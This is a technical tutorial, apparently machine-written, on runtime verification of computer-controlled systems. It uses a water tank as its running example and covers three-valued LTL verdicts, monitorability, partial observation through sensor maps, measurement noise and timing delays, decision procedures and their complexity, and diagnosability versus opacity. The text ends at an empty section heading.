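# Monitoring with partial sight: which properties a runtime monitor can decide, and whether it can trust its sensors

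## What a runtime monitor does and when a property can be monitored

Runtime verification checks a computer system, or a machine that a computer controls, against a precise requirement while the system runs. A program called the monitor takes readings from the system one at a time. After each reading, it gives a verdict that the system has met the requirement, has broken it, or has so far done neither for certain. Engineers can attach a response to a verdict, such as an alarm, a log entry or a recovery routine.

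Runtime monitoring is related to two better-known methods, model checking and testing. Model checking examines every run a system could produce before the system is switched on, which requires a complete description of the system. Testing feeds the system chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A monitor follows only the run in progress. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, note that monitoring can therefore be used on black boxes, systems for which nobody has a model. The drawback is that a run in progress is incomplete. A server or a pump controller has no planned end, so its monitor only ever observes the beginning of a run. That is enough to decide some requirements, but others can never be decided this way, however long the monitor waits.

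### Traces, properties and verdicts

Suppose a water tank's level is a whole number from 0 to 5 and starts at 0. At levels 0 to 4, it rises or falls by at most one per step. Level 5 is an overflow, after which a relief valve always brings the level to 2 in the next step. One possible history begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1.

Such a history is called a trace, which is the sequence of true states or events that a system goes through. The theory treats traces as infinite because nobody knows in advance when the system will stop. A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable. For the tank, the property is "the level is never 5", which is the set of all infinite sequences of levels that contain no 5.

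Nobody can write out an infinite set trace by trace, so engineers usually describe it with a formula. The standard notation is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from simple statements, p and q, that are true or false in each state ("the level is 5", "the valve is open"), joins them with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and adds operators for time:

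- G p, "always p", holds at a given moment if p holds then and at every later moment.
- F p, "eventually p", holds if p holds then or at some later moment.
- X p, "next p", holds if p holds one step later.
- p U q, "p until q", holds if q holds then or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before q does. So q has to arrive. If q holds already, p need not hold at all.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first moment. The tank's property is G ¬(level = 5).

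The monitor has only a finite prefix of the trace, the part up to now. Call the prefix u and the formula φ. Bauer and colleagues define the verdict by looking at every infinite sequence w that could follow u:

- The verdict is true if u followed by w satisfies φ for every w.
- It is false if u followed by w violates φ for every w.
- It is unknown if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

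In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) defend keeping infinite traces in a theory about finite observations because the system's behaviour goes on and only the observation of it is finite. They also checked the definitions and proofs with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

An example from Bauer and colleagues shows why two verdicts would be too few. A C++ program sets up certain global objects before its main routine begins, in an order the language does not specify. If the program starts a parallel thread during that phase, the thread may need a lock that does not exist yet. The requirement is therefore "no thread starts until initialisation is complete", or ¬spawn U init. Its monitor has three states, one for each of the verdicts unknown, true and false. It starts in the unknown state and stays there until one of the two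 events happens. If init comes first, the verdict becomes true, and if spawn comes first, it becomes false. After that, no later event can change the verdict. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report true or false before either event had happened, and the next event could prove it wrong.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is good if its verdict is true and bad if its verdict is false. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced these terms in 2001. Any extension of a good prefix is good and any extension of a bad prefix is bad, so a verdict of true or false is final.

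The verdict "unknown" covers two different situations. In the C++ program, before either event, the next reading may well decide the verdict. But after some prefixes, no continuation can yield a true or false verdict. Bauer and colleagues named these ugly prefixes. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) point out in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that a monitor that has read one keeps consuming resources, even though it will return "unknown" for as long as it runs.

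Bauer and colleagues built the classical definition of monitorability on a 2006 paper by Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, that is, if every finite prefix u has some finite continuation v such that u followed by v is good or bad.

The definition of monitorability guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but the monitor may never reach one. For example, "the level is never 5" is monitorable, but if a tank's level never reaches 5, its monitor stays at "unknown" forever.

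A property is weakly monitorable if at least one finite prefix is good or bad. A monitor may then reach a verdict, although some beginnings could make that impossible. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) trace the classical and weak definitions to Pnueli and Zaks, who defined monitorability relative to a given prefix. Later writers required it for every prefix (the classical definition) or for at least one (the weak definition).

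### Which properties qualify

Two large families of properties, safety and co-safety, can always be monitored. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so that every violation shows up in finite time. "The level is never 5" is a safety property because any trace that violates it contains a 5, and the prefix ending in that 5 is bad. A property is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, as with "the level eventually reaches 3".

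Every safety property is monitorable. If every continuation of a prefix u satisfies the property, u is good. Otherwise, some continuation gives a trace that violates the property, and by the definition of safety that trace has a bad prefix. If this bad prefix is at most as long as u, then u is itself bad. If it is longer, it extends u, so a bad verdict is still possible. A verdict is possible in every case, so u is not ugly. The same argument works for co-safety properties with "good" and "bad" exchanged.

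The property "p happens infinitely often", written G F p, means that at every step, p holds then or later. After any finite prefix, however often p has occurred in it, the trace satisfies the formula if p holds at every later step and violates it if p never holds again. So no prefix is good or bad, and every prefix is ugly, including the empty one with which the monitor starts. With a deadline, a monitor can detect violations. For example, "in every ten consecutive steps, p happens at least once" is a safety property, and ten steps in a row without p form a bad prefix.

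The table gives some standard cases, most from Bollig's lecture notes in *Runtime Verification* (2026). The third column lists the firm verdicts that are possible when the monitor starts.

| Formula | In words | Possible verdicts | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p always holds | false | yes | no | yes |
| F p | p holds at some point | true | no | yes | yes |
| X p | p holds at the second step | true, false | yes | yes | yes |
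| p U q | p holds until q does | true, false | no | yes | yes |
| G ¬p ∧ F q | p never happens and q eventually does | false | no | no | yes |
| G F p | p happens infinitely often | none | no | no | no |
| F G p | from some point on, p always holds | none | no | no | no |
| X p ∨ G F p | p holds at the second step or infinitely often | true | no | no | only weakly |

The last row shows how the first steps of a run can make a property impossible to decide. If p holds at the second step, the verdict is true. If it does not, the formula holds only if G F p does, and the monitor can never reach a verdict.

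The fifth row, an example from Aceto and colleagues, shows that some properties other than safety properties can be monitored, contrary to a common belief. Let p be a failure and q a success. A failure can still follow any prefix and would settle the property as false, so there are no ugly prefixes. But it is not a safety property, because a trace in which neither event ever occurs violates it without having a bad prefix.

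This affects how to interpret a monitor that never reaches a verdict, as Bauer and colleagues showed with a formula of the same kind. If we knew that a monitor for a safety property would answer "unknown" for ever, we could conclude that the trace was acceptable, since a violation would have produced a bad prefix at some point. This is why people take a long quiet spell as good news. With "no failure, and eventually a success", however, the monitor answers "unknown" for ever both on a trace with one success and no failures, which satisfies the property, and on a trace with no events at all, which violates it, so we could not infer from the output whether the property holds.

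Non-monitorable formulas occur in practice. In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic checker on 97 LTL formulas from a well-known collection of specifications for real systems and found 55 monitorable and 42 not. (Bauer and colleagues had earlier counted 54 and 43. The counts differ over one formula, which, according to Chen and colleagues, the earlier team had classified by inspecting its monitor by hand.) Of the 55 monitorable formulas, 40 could only yield the verdict false, 6 could only yield true, and 9 could yield either. The label "monitorable" doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer may waste effort writing a routine for a verdict that can't occur. The large share of formulas that can only yield false is consistent with Havelund and Peled's (2023) description, in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, of the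 field as concentrating on safety properties.

Aceto and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of "monitorable" in the literature, and some authors apply the term only to safety properties, which would exclude the fifth row of the table. The classical definition is the usual starting point, and it applies here unless a qualifier indicates another meaning.

### What the classical theory takes for granted

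Behind these results stand three assumptions about the monitor's situation.

The first is full observation, which means that each reading shows the entire state, or at least everything the property mentions. Bollig lists this among the conditions of classical runtime verification. A real tank might have just a float switch, which shows only whether the water is above a certain mark. An observation map, the function from true states to readings, describes this limit.

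The second is that the monitor has no information about the system. In Bollig's terms the system is "the most permissive one", meaning that any sequence of states could occur. The definition of the verdicts reflects this, since it covers every continuation w, whether or not the system could produce it. After the readings 0, 1, 2, the classical monitor for the tank treats an immediate jump to 5 as possible, although the water cannot rise that fast. It would also accept a 4 straight after a 5, regardless of the relief valve. A monitor that took the rules into account would exclude some of these continuations, and so may reach verdicts that the classical one cannot.

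The third assumption, often unstated, is that every reading arrives intact, exactly once and in the right order. This does not always hold in practice. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) cites messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, NASA's Curiosity rover mission, that sometimes arrive out of order. It also cites drones whose lost telemetry causes spurious readings, so engineers have to adjust the monitors by hand.

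The following sections drop these assumptions one at a time, using the tank as the running example. While all three hold, monitoring the tank is straightforward because the monitor reads the true level at every step. On the history 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, it outputs "unknown" for the first five readings and "false" at the sixth, the 5, which is the same step in which the tank overflows. The verdict remains "false" after the valve lowers the water to 2.

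## Describing what the monitor can see

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the perfect level gauge with a cheaper sensor whose scale ends at 4. It shows the true level from 0 to 4 but still shows 4 at level 5, so an overflow produces the same reading as a nearly full tank. To work out which verdicts the monitor can no longer give, an engineer must first write down which reading each true state produces.

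### The observation map

The observation map, a function obs from states to readings, describes what the monitor can see. For the tank's sensor, obs(x) = x for the levels 0 to 4, and obs(5) = 4. We extend the map to a trace by applying it to each state in turn. The trace 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 gives the readings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 2, 1.

The monitor has to work in the other direction, from each reading to the levels that could have produced it:

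| Reading | Levels it allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 |

Two traces are indistinguishable at a given moment if they have produced the same readings up to then. At the sixth step, a trace that begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is indistinguishable from one that begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. A monitor can still distinguish two states that give the same reading now if their earlier readings differed.

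Bollig uses this relation to define knowledge. The monitor knows a statement P if P holds on every possible trace with the same readings up to the present. The system model determines which traces are possible, and without a model every sequence of states is possible. After the readings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, the tank's monitor knows that the level has been at least 4 for two steps, but not whether the tank has overflowed.

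The verdict is still true if the monitor knows that the trace satisfies the property, false if it knows that the trace violates it, and unknown otherwise. When every reading shows the full state and there is no system model, this definition reduces to the classical one.

As long as the sensor meets its specification, whatever the monitor knows is true, because the actual trace is always among those compared. Knowledge also lasts, since further readings can only remove traces from the comparison.

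If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same readings, no processing of those readings can tell them apart. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for programs that decide at run time which actions to permit. There are still two ways to stay safe. Designers can show in advance that the unsafe state never occurs, for instance because a mechanical cut-off stops the inflow at level 4, or the controller can take only actions that are acceptable in both states, such as opening a drain at every reading of 4. If the two states produce certain readings with somewhat different frequencies, the limit relaxes, but only in proportion to that difference.

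### Hidden propositions and grouped values

The simplest map shows some propositions and hides the rest, so a list of the visible ones is enough to define it. In Bollig's notation, a state is the set of propositions that hold in it. If the monitor can see p and r but not the error e, the state {p, e} produces the reading {p}. This kind of map suits software, whose developers choose which events to log.

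A hidden event may still show up indirectly. In one of Bollig's example systems, p holds at every step unless an error occurs, and two steps after an error the reading changes permanently to r. A monitor with a model of this system can detect the error as soon as r appears. In another system, p continues forever with or without an error, so no monitor can detect the error.

In a third system, p is false only at the step where the error occurs, and the reading at that step is empty. A monitor that receives a reading at every step, even an empty one, can detect the gap. But if the channel transmits only non-empty readings, the monitor receives an unbroken run of p's and cannot detect the error. The engineer therefore has to specify whether the monitor receives an empty reading or no reading when there is nothing to report.

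Other maps clip or group values. The tank's sensor clips, a float switch sorts all levels into two groups, and rounding also groups values. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) applies rounding to time, replacing each exact timestamp with an interval whose ends are whole numbers. Coarse recording can also lose the order of events. *Probabilistic and Non-Deterministic Event Data in Process Mining* (2022) gives the example of a log that records only the day, so all of a day's events have the same timestamp.

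Grouping puts every state in exactly one group, which keeps the table of allowed states short. Grouping is the wrong choice for a sensor that can give different readings for the same state at different times.

### Readings within a known error

For such a sensor, the map can assign a range of readings to each true value. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) requires each reading to lie within a known distance Δ of the true value y, so the map assigns to y every reading from y − Δ to y + Δ. The monitor can conclude that P holds if P holds on every possible trace that could have produced the readings.

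States no longer fall into separate groups. With Δ = 0.1, the true values 1.0 and 1.2 can both produce the reading 1.1, and 1.2 and 1.4 can both produce 1.3, but 1.0 and 1.4 have no reading in common.

In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which is constant but not exactly known. Their simpler monitor compares each reading only with the one before. Each reading can be off by up to Δ, so the monitor accepts any two consecutive readings at most 2Δ apart. Suppose Δ = 0.1 and the readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Consecutive readings differ by 0.08, which is less than 2Δ = 0.2, so the monitor accepts them all.

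Yet no constant speed fits all four readings. The first allows speeds from 0.40 to 0.60. The second raises the minimum to 0.48, the third to 0.56, and the fourth to 0.64, which is above the maximum of 0.60. Mitsch and Platzer's second monitor keeps such a running range and so detects gradual drift. With the pairwise check, the undetected discrepancy can grow with every step, up to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps. The running range is closer to the definition of knowledge, which uses the whole history of readings.

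Their safety proofs assume "non-faulty sensors", meaning no reading is ever off by more than Δ. According to a footnote, this assumption relies on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers.

A single bound on a sensor's error can also be too crude. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) follows the measurement standard ISO 5725 and splits the error into an unknown but constant offset for each sensor and a part that varies between measurements. In one example, a warehouse robot measures distances with an offset of up to 0.9 and a varying error of up to 0.1. If we treated each reading as independently off by up to 1.0, the difference between two readings from the same sensor could be wrong by up to 2.0. But the offset cancels when we subtract, so the difference is wrong by at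 most 0.2.

The split can also reveal a violation that no single reading shows. Suppose the robot has to stay inside a safe area, and its measured position is close to the edge at two points of its path. The live monitor judges each step separately and raises no alarm, because the share of the error range outside the area is below the specification's 65 per cent threshold at both points. Analysing the complete recording shows that the robot was inside at the first point only if the offset was positive, which contradicts the measurement at the second. So every trace that fits the readings leaves the safe area somewhere. To track a shared offset exactly, a monitor has to store its equations for all earlier steps. Finkbeiner and colleagues accept some loss of precision in the live version so that its memory use stays constant.

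### Uncertain times

Times can be uncertain in the same way as values. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) represents an observation as the set of all timed event sequences that fit what the monitor received. This is the most general format here because one observation can combine hidden events, uncertain times and uncertain counts.

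Suppose a monitor checks the property "a occurs within the first 10 time units, and b does not occur within the first 20", but cannot see b. It detects that a occurred at time 0, once between times 6 and 7, and once between 15 and 16. Any number of b's could have occurred in between, so the verdict is unknown. If we also assume that b never occurs in the first time unit or within ten units after an a, the first a excludes b up to time 10, the second at least up to 16, and the third at least up to 25. The verdict at time 16 is therefore true, even though the monitor cannot see b and has an exact time for only one of the three a's.

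The delay between the system and the monitor has a constant part, the latency, and a varying part, the jitter. In *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues (2024) show why separating them is useful. Their example property requires an event *a* within 10 milliseconds and no event *b* within 20. The monitor receives *a* at 17.3 and *b* at 27.1. For the property to hold, *a* must have been delayed by at least 7.3 milliseconds and *b* by less than 7.1. The latency is the same for both, so jitter would have to account for the difference of more than 0.2. If the jitter is known to be below 0.2, the verdict is false, whatever the latency is. If the jitter can reach 0.3 and the latency lies between 4.5 and 8, the verdict is unknown.

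### Verdicts with more than two values

A coarse map may leave a yes-or-no question open but still partly answer a more detailed one. If the tank's monitor must report the highest level so far, a reading of 4 rules out 0 to 3 and leaves 4 and 5 possible. In *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2022) develop this idea by studying which values a monitor can rule out after finitely many readings.

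In their example, processes lock and free shared resources, and the verdict lists which process holds which resource. The monitor starts while the program is already running, so it has missed the beginning of the trace. If the first event it receives for a resource is a "free", that event shows which process held the resource when monitoring began. If the first event is a "lock", the resource was available then.

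Gorostiaga and Sánchez then vary the map by replacing some events with "nop", which marks a step where nothing happens. If the map hides "lock" events, the monitor can never rule out that a resource that appears available was already taken. If it hides "free" events, the monitor can never rule out that a resource that appears taken was available. If it hides both, the monitor can rule out nothing. So the gain from richer verdicts depends on which events the map keeps.

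### When "not reported" is taken for "false"

Replacing a hidden event with "nop" is risky if anyone later forgets the replacement, because the hidden event then looks like no event. The most common modelling error is similar. In the standard notation, a state is the set of propositions that hold, so any proposition missing from the set counts as false. If a sensor fails to report a proposition and the engineer passes the incomplete set to an ordinary monitor, the monitor treats the unreported proposition as false.

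*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) demonstrates the consequences with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rover cannot always tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or distinguish alpha, beta and gamma radiation. The table shows the paper's example run.

| Step | What is true | What an ordinary monitor receives | What is really left open |
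|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing to report | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | at barrel 1, cut, gamma radiation | at barrel 1 | damage, radiation |
| 2 | at barrel 2, cut, gamma radiation, returning to base | at barrel 2, returning to base | damage, radiation |
| 3 | cut | nothing | damage |
| 4 | warning sent | warning sent | nothing |

One property requires that at some point the rover finds no cut at a barrel and moves on to the next. The ordinary monitor gives the verdict "true" at step 2 because no cut was reported at barrel 1, although the barrel did have one. Another property requires that the rover never returns to base without gamma radiation. The monitor gives the verdict "false", although the radiation was there. A fully sighted monitor would have given "unknown" both times. The first mistake is more dangerous because the rover's control software could continue the inspection based on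 that verdict.

Ferrando and Malvone address this by duplicating the propositions. They replace p with two marks, "p is true" and "p is false", and a reading with neither mark leaves p open. Propositions that the monitor cannot tell apart share a pair of marks. The group {cut, stain} is marked "true" only if both hold and "false" only if neither does. At step 1 there is a cut but no stain, so the group gets no mark.

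Both wrong verdicts disappear. The verdict on the first property becomes "unknown, but never violated from the monitor's point of view", and the verdict on the second becomes "unknown, but never satisfied". The monitor can never confirm the second property because it can never determine whether there was gamma radiation at step 2. Ferrando and Malvone also prove that whenever their monitor returns true or false, a monitor with full visibility would return the same verdict.

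The encoding wastes some information. A group gets a mark whenever its members agree, so a missing mark means they disagree. The mark is missing at step 1, so the barrel must have a cut or a stain but not both. By the definition of knowledge above, the monitor knows that the barrel has a cut or a stain. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor does not use this, so it would leave the property "no barrel ever has a cut or a stain" undecided.

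They also describe a "rational" monitor, which can spend resources to see more. Distinguishing cuts from stains uses 2 units of a resource such as battery power, distinguishing the types of radiation uses 3, and the budget is 3. An "active" monitor selects which distinctions to make once, weighing the resources each one uses against how much the formula depends on it. A "reactive" monitor selects again after each time window.

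The difference matters for a property that requires either that no cut appears in the step after the rover is at a barrel or that no gamma radiation occurs at a barrel. The property is false only if both conditions fail. The active monitor can check only one of them, so it reaches no verdict. The reactive monitor, with windows of two steps, separates the radiation types first and the damage types second, finds both violations and returns false. It would have failed in the opposite order because the relevant cut comes in the second window. The two options had equal scores, and the monitor separated the radiation types first only because it breaks ties in favor of the larger group.

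In a test with 10,000 random formulas on 100 random traces, 1.7 per cent of runs could never reach a verdict under Ferrando and Malvone's best scoring rule, compared with 3.0 per cent under a rule that treated all propositions alike. About half of all runs ended in plain "unknown" under either rule. Choosing which propositions to observe helps most when the score reflects the particular system and property.

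### Judging a proposed map

Anyone who has to approve an observation map can go through it point by point:

- Resolution: Which states produce the same reading, and how far can a reading be from the true value? If there is an error bound, how much of it is a constant offset?
- Range: What does the sensor show beyond the ends of its scale? The tank's sensor fails here, because it merges level 5 with level 4 and the property depends on the difference.
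- Delay: How large are the latency and the jitter, and can readings overtake each other? Fränzle and colleagues, for example, assume that jitter never changes the order of events.
- Missing data: Does a missing entry mean "false", "nothing happened" or "not observed"? Bartocci (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, considers programs that switch monitoring off at times to save computing effort, and puts an explicit gap symbol in the trace. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) requires the monitor to know both when the data stopped and when they became reliable again.
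- Who vouches for each answer: A manufacturer may guarantee the resolution and range of a sensor but has no control over the network that delivers its readings, so different answers may need different guarantors. If nobody will vouch for a bound, the engineer should widen it until somebody does. Cimatti and colleagues prove that less precise observations can only make verdicts less specific, so a bound that is too wide costs verdicts. A bound that is too narrow can exclude the true trace and make a verdict wrong.

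## Deciding whether a property can still be monitored

When a monitor can observe the full state, whether a property is monitorable depends only on the property. When a sensor hides part of the state, it also depends on the observation map and the system model, because the model determines which hidden events could have produced the readings. The same requirement can therefore be monitorable for one tank but not for another with an identical sensor. Engineers can check this before they switch the system on.

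### Monitorability of a model and a property

Call a sequence of readings feasible if some trace in the system model produces it. Bollig defines monitorability for a pair, a system model and a property, seen through a given observation map. The pair is monitorable if every feasible sequence of readings u has a finite continuation v such that:

- u followed by v is also feasible, and
- after u followed by v, the monitor knows that the trace satisfies the property or knows that the trace violates it.

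This is the classical definition when the monitor has full observation and the model permits every sequence of states. The terms good, bad and ugly here apply to sequences of readings, so an ugly prefix is a feasible sequence of readings after which no feasible continuation yields a verdict.

A monitor can reach a verdict about an event it never observes. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while, and then either a hidden error occurs and the reading is r from that step on, or no error ever occurs and the reading is s from then on. The property is "an error occurs at some point". The verdict is unknown during the idle phase, but the next reading could be r, which would show that the property holds, or s, which would show that it fails. The property is therefore monitorable for this system.

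Safety no longer guarantees monitorability when observation is partial. It does under full observation, because every violation produces a bad prefix of the trace. With a coarse sensor map, a harmless prefix may produce the same readings as the bad one, so the monitor must stay at "unknown". Ciccone and colleagues instead call a property a safety property if every violating behaviour has some finite observation that proves the violation. They show that such properties are monitorable, provided that any two observations of the same behaviour can be merged into a more detailed one. By their definition, "the level is never 5" is not a safety property for a tank whose sensor shows 4 at level 5, unless a model supplies the missing information.

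### The decision procedure

Bollig proves that a program can decide monitorability for any LTL property and any model given as a Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph in which each arrow is labelled with the true state of the system at one step and some nodes are marked as accepting. A trace belongs to the model if some path labelled with it passes through accepting nodes infinitely often. This condition lets a modeller require that something eventually happens without setting a deadline.

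The procedure has five steps:

1. Combine the model and the property in one automaton whose nodes carry a label, "satisfied" or "violated", for the trace as a whole. The label can depend on the future, so the automaton guesses it, and the acceptance condition excludes every path whose guess turns out wrong. Then delete all nodes from which no accepting path continues.
2. Track every node that is compatible with the readings. Bollig calls the result a belief set. It starts with the initial node alone. After each reading, the new set contains every node that an arrow reaches from the old set, as long as the true state on that arrow produces the reading.
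3. Build two monitors from the belief sets. The "known true" monitor accepts when every node in the set has the label "satisfied", and the "known false" monitor accepts when every node has the label "violated".
4. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the feasible sequences of readings.
5. Run all three machines in parallel on the same readings. Their joint positions form a finite graph. The pair is monitorable if, from every position that feasible readings can reach, further feasible readings can lead to a position where one of the two monitors accepts.

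The fourth step, the feasibility check, is needed because readings that the system cannot produce leave the belief set empty, and an empty set trivially meets both conditions in step 3. Without the check, the procedure would treat impossible readings as a way to reach a verdict.

If the check in step 5 fails at some position, the readings that lead there are an ugly prefix, which gives the engineer a concrete counterexample. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) describes an older form of this check for the classical case, which builds the three-valued monitor and searches it for a "?-trap", a state that outputs "unknown" and has no path to a verdict. For the formula a ∧ X G F b (a holds now, and b holds infinitely often from the next step on), the monitor enters such a trap if a holds at the first step.

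### Three versions of the tank

The tank's clipped sensor shows 4 at both level 4 and level 5, and the property to monitor is "the level is never 5".

With no model, every reading of 4 could come from level 4. Any sequence of readings is consistent with a trace without an overflow, so the monitor can never determine that the property is false. It can never determine that the property is true either, because an overflow could always follow. Every prefix is ugly, including the empty one, so there is no point in running the monitor.

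The monitor can also use a model of the tank's rules, in which the level changes by at most one per step, except that it drops to 2 after an overflow. Level 4 can then lead to 3, 4 or 5 but not directly to 2, so a reading of 4 followed by 2 proves an overflow. On the trace 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, the monitor reaches the verdict "false" at the seventh step, one step later than with a perfect gauge. The pair is monitorable because from any level the water can rise to 5 and then drop to 2, which produces those two readings.

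Suppose the valve brings the water to 3 instead. Replacing every 5 with a 4 in any trace with overflows gives a trace that produces the same readings and still obeys the rules, since level 4 can stay at 4 or fall to 3. The readings therefore never rule out a trace without overflows, so the monitor can never return "false". An overflow also always remains possible, so the monitor can never return "true", and every prefix is ugly again.

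The table follows the belief sets on one overflow with each valve.

| Step | Reading, valve drops to 2 | Levels still possible | Reading, valve drops to 3 | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | the level shown | 0, 1, 2, 3 | the level shown |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4, or 5 (overflow) | 4 | 4, or 5 (overflow) |
| 7 | 2 | 2, after an overflow | 3 | 3, with or without an earlier overflow |
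| 8 | 1 | 1, after an overflow | 2 | 2, with or without an earlier overflow |

A monitor can detect an overflow only if the step after it looks different from every step that can follow level 4. A drop to 0, 1 or 2 meets this condition, but a drop to 3 does not. A designer can therefore make overflows detectable without changing the level sensor, either by choosing a different valve setting or by adding a contact that reports when the valve opens. The verdict still relies on the rule that water cannot fall two levels in one step on its own, which a large leak would break.

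### How hard the decision is

How hard it is to decide whether a property can still be monitored depends on how the property is written down. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. EXPSPACE allows exponential growth. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE.

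For the classical case, with full observation and no model, the results are:

- For a deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each input leaves at most one arrow to follow, Bauer gives a polynomial-time method.
- For Büchi automata in general, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, sketch a method that goes through the reachable sets of nodes one at a time. For each set, it looks for a continuation after which the automaton accepts everything or nothing.
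- For LTL formulas, the problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable in EXPSPACE. Nobody has closed the gap.

Sources disagree about the complexity of deciding monitorability when the property is given as a formula. Bauer argued in 2010 that this case is PSPACE-complete too, but Diekert and colleagues could confirm only the lower bound. Their upper bound comes from translating the formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger, and applying the method for automata. They also studied liveness, the question whether every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies the formula. Bauer's paper lists liveness as PSPACE-complete, but they proved it EXPSPACE-complete. They credit Bauer with warning them in 2012 that the published proofs on liveness were unconvincing. Bollig's 2026 notes still give PSPACE-hardness and an EXPSPACE upper bound for monitorability, so its exact complexity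 is best treated as open.

Building a monitor for a property can be harder than deciding whether the property can be monitored. A monitor built from an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) reports that this bound is tight. Diekert and colleagues give the example of the property "the trace begins with the word w". Any monitor for it has to check w letter by letter and needs two more states than w has letters, but it is obvious without building one that the property is monitorable.

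Partial observation adds the belief sets, and a combined automaton with n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ of them. A program can generate the sets one at a time and keep only the current ones in memory, so for a fixed property it needs memory polynomial in the size of the model. The running time can still be exponential.

The problem gets much harder when several observers reason about one another, as in "the operator knows that the monitor knows of the fault". *Model Checking Linear Temporal Logic with Standpoint Modalities* (2025) summarises the exact complexity of checking such formulas against a model, which depends on how often the formula switches from one observer's knowledge to another's. With a single observer there are no switches, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Each nested switch adds an exponential to the memory required. According to Bollig, adding knowledge to timed systems, which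 track exact times, quickly leads to problems that no program can decide.

### Diagnosability and opacity

Monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible. Two related concepts concern what the monitor actually comes to know. Here e is a fault that the sensor does not show, K means "the monitor knows that", and P means "at some point up to now".

- A system is diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, the monitor eventually knows that one has occurred: G(e → F K P e). The standard version also sets a fixed limit D on the delay.
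- A system is opaque if the monitor never knows that a fault has occurred: G ¬K P e. Opacity comes from security, where e is a secret, such as access to a confidential file, that an outsider must not be able to infer.

Bollig compares four systems, including the three with a hidden error described earlier. In all four, the reading stays at p as long as no error occurs, which can be forever. The last column of the table applies the definition of monitorability to the property "no error ever occurs".

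| Effect of an error on the readings | When the error becomes known | Opaque | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| They change to r for good two steps later | within two steps | no | yes |
| None | never | yes | no |
| One empty reading at the step of the error | immediately | no | yes |
| They change to r for good after a finite delay of any length | eventually, with no fixed limit | no | yes |

In these four systems, the property is monitorable exactly when the system is diagnosable, meaning that every error eventually becomes known. Diagnosability implies monitorability in every system. After any feasible sequence of readings, if some compatible trace contains an error, past or future, that trace leads to the verdict "false". If no compatible trace contains an error, the verdict is already "true".

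The converse is false, since a property can be monitorable even when the system is not diagnosable. For example, some errors in a system might change the reading to r after two steps, while others have no effect. After any number of p's, an r could still appear and prove an error, so the property is monitorable. But the system is not diagnosable, because the monitor can never detect the errors that have no effect.

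A system can be both opaque and monitorable. Suppose the system whose errors have no effect on the readings also has a safe shutdown, which is possible only if no error has occurred and after which the reading is r forever. The monitor can never detect an error, so the system is opaque. Yet after any number of p's the next reading could be r, which would prove that no error has occurred or ever will. The property is monitorable only because the verdict "true" remains possible. So an operator who learns that "no error ever occurs" is monitorable cannot conclude that the monitor can raise an alarm.

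A fixed limit on the delay also lets the monitor learn from the absence of an alarm. Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when, on every fault-free run, the monitor knows at each step after the first D that no fault had occurred up to D steps earlier. The tank whose valve drops to 2 has a delay of one step, so at every step without an alarm, its monitor knows that there had been no overflow up to the step before. But in the last system in the table, even a million p's in a row do not rule out an error that has already happened.

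Diagnosability with a fixed delay is also easier to check than opacity. A counterexample is a pair of traces with the same readings, one with a fault at some step k and one with no fault up to step k + D. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the model side by side, in time polynomial in the size of the model and D. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, because every trace with a secret needs a matching trace without one, and different secret traces may need different matches.

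### When a finer map makes a property non-monitorable

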